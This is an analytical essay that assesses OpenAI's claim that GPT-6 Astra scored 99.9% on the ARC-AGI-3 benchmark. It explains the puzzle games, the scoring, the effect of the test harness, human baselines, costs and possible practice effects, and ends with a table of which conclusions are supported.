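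## Judging a published claim: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Most people will never run an evaluation like this and have to judge published claims instead. On 3 September 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The best score when the benchmark was released in March was 0.5%.

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model and published two scores, 99.9% and 62.7%. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone, but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, saying that people may look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according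 to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they learned earlier.

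ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names four abilities the games are meant to test: exploring, working out how the game behaves, deciding what to aim for, and planning and carrying out the moves.

The idea comes from François Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, if two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense, because a developer can produce it with enough training.

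Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 with that paper. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, and the test taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version in the same format, followed in March 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026)).

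### How the score works

ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people per game. It kept only games that at least two people finished on their first attempt. Of the chosen games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and 55 are reserved for a competition. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private games but uses them to test commercial models over the internet. Both of Astra's scores are for these games.

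For each level, the human baseline *h* is the number of moves that the median successful player needed. A model that completes the level in *a* moves scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%.

Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The total score is the average over all games, and extra efficiency on one level can't make up for failing another.

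### Which system scored 99.9%

The two scores come from the same model in different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
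|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's headline score is the best of several runs, but this makes little difference here because every Provider Adapter run scored at least 96.7%. The choice of harness affects the score far more than the effort setting does. The adapter runs also cost less. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run, which used a different harness.

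OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

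The best argument for the Provider Adapter is that it tests the model in the form people use. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products. The people in the study could also remember what they had just been thinking. The adapter's settings contain no information about the games, unlike some harnesses that researchers have built for the benchmark. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Chollet also accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects anything made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

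The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between two scores to the models. It also keeps the model's notes visible, while the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, since writing good notes is part of coping with an unfamiliar task.

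The adapter seems the fairer test of what Astra can do, because few real tasks require forgetting one's reasoning after every move. The Standard score is the one to use for comparing Astra with a rival until ARC Prize has tested the rivals with their own companies' settings.

Many news reports mixed results from the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did this. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

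At high effort, Astra scored 54.8%, about 25 points more than the 30.2% Claude Opus 5 scored in July. Each game's score lies between 0 and 100%, so with 55 games the standard error of that gap should be no more than about 9 points, and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparisons with the March models are less exact because ARC Prize later reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

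Opus 5 may do much better with other software too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 with ordinary programming tools. If Opus 5 got that score on unpublished games, Astra's advantage may come mostly from memory and tools. The score would mean little if it came from the public games, since a program can score 100% on those by replaying human solutions.

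### What "human parity" means

In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, says Astra is "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, so they don't apply to the 99.9% run or the Standard harness.

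ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people finished each game, which ARC Prize requires before including it, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games, and people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose the measure to get the result. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize publishes the rule. But a reader who took 100% to be the average person's score would have badly overestimated the gap in March, and would underestimate Astra's lead over ordinary players now.

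The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed a level. Only two of 12 people finished the game sp80, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two people. But the failures partly reflect a lack of patience. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although people had at least 20. They received $115 to $140 for a session and only $5 for each game they finished, so many had little reason to persist.

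Counting moves is a reasonable way to measure how much experience a player needed, the focus of Chollet's definition, but it doesn't measure how much the player thought between moves. A person may press a key to see what happens because that is quicker than working it out, while a model can reason for thousands of words first. Some of Astra's advantage in moves may therefore come from thinking longer before each one.

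Astra costs more per game than human players. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If people finish 42% of their attempts, that comes to about $35 per finished game, or a tenth of Astra's cost.

### Whether practice could explain the gain

Practice probably doesn't explain the gap between the two harnesses, because the same model produced both scores, but it could explain some of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

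ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the earlier benchmarks. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts, millions of times over. The test puzzles are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, even if it hasn't seen those exact ones. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 represent colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't explained the code, so it had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC data.

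ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 with this in mind. The semi-private games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work differently, so memorising the public games wouldn't produce a score of 99.9%. Training on thousands of invented grid games with hidden rules might help much more. OpenAI was studying the benchmark closely by July, so it had the opportunity to train on such games, but that doesn't show that it did. There is also a small risk of leaks, as with any private test that runs on a company's servers.

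It is fair for Astra to have had some practice, since the people in the study had presumably played video games before. Heavy practice on games in this format would undermine the claim, because Astra's few moves would then no longer be evidence that it needed little experience to learn.

Astra's notes offer some evidence that it worked out the games as it played. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who is usually sceptical about language models, found this impressive. He thinks the main unknown is how robust the ability is. A model could also have learned to write such notes by practising on similar games, so the notes don't settle the question. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) may help, because it recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played and collected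 the published records of several models to compare how they explore.

### Evidence outside the benchmark

Astra's scores rose considerably on tasks other than grid games. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software tasks, it scored 57.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Astra also solved mathematical problems that no human had solved. We wouldn't expect these results if Astra were only better at grid games, so they make it more likely that at least part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 is real and general.

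Evidence about ordinary work is weaker. Astra scored 9.6% on GDPx, although safety filters lowered that figure. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economic work, yet the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. In November, OpenAI said that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on its internal GDPval v2 (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). That difference alone doesn't show how much of the work either version can do.

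ARC Prize argues that the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks signalled the arrival of reasoning models and useful coding agents. That evidence concerns only timing, and many other scores were rising in the same period. To show that ARC-AGI-3 has predictive validity, someone would have to check whether models that do better on it also learn unfamiliar work faster. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

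### The verdict

| Conclusion | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| With its reasoning preserved, Astra can solve nearly all of the semi-private games | Supported | ARC Prize ran the test, and all effort settings gave similar scores |
| Astra is much better at these games than GPT-5.6 Sol | Supported | It scored 55 points higher in the Standard harness |
| Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 | Partly supported | True with the Provider Adapter, but 37 points remain in the Standard harness |
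| Astra learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Partly supported | It needs fewer moves than successful players, but costs more and may have practised on similar games |
| Astra is the best model at such games | Partly supported | It leads in the Standard harness, but rivals haven't had an equivalent adapter test |
| Astra can learn a new job as efficiently as a person | Unsupported | Nobody has compared scores on the games with learning at work |
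| Astra is AGI | Unsupported | One narrow kind of game can't represent every skill a human can acquire |

The most useful further test would be a set of unfamiliar tasks in a format that no developer has seen, such as operating an imaginary machine through written commands. The designers would keep the format secret until Astra's training had ended. People and models would start with the same information, and the people would earn enough for finishing to discourage them from giving up. Each model would run both in a common harness and with its own company's general settings.

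If Astra again needed no more attempts than the people, practice on grid games would be a poor explanation for its success, and the claim about learning unfamiliar games would be much better supported. If it did far worse while people did about as well as before, the 99.9% would look more like skill at one kind of game. A good result still wouldn't support the claim about jobs. To support that claim, Astra would have to learn a real office's procedures alongside new employees, with the same training and the same supervisor judging their work.
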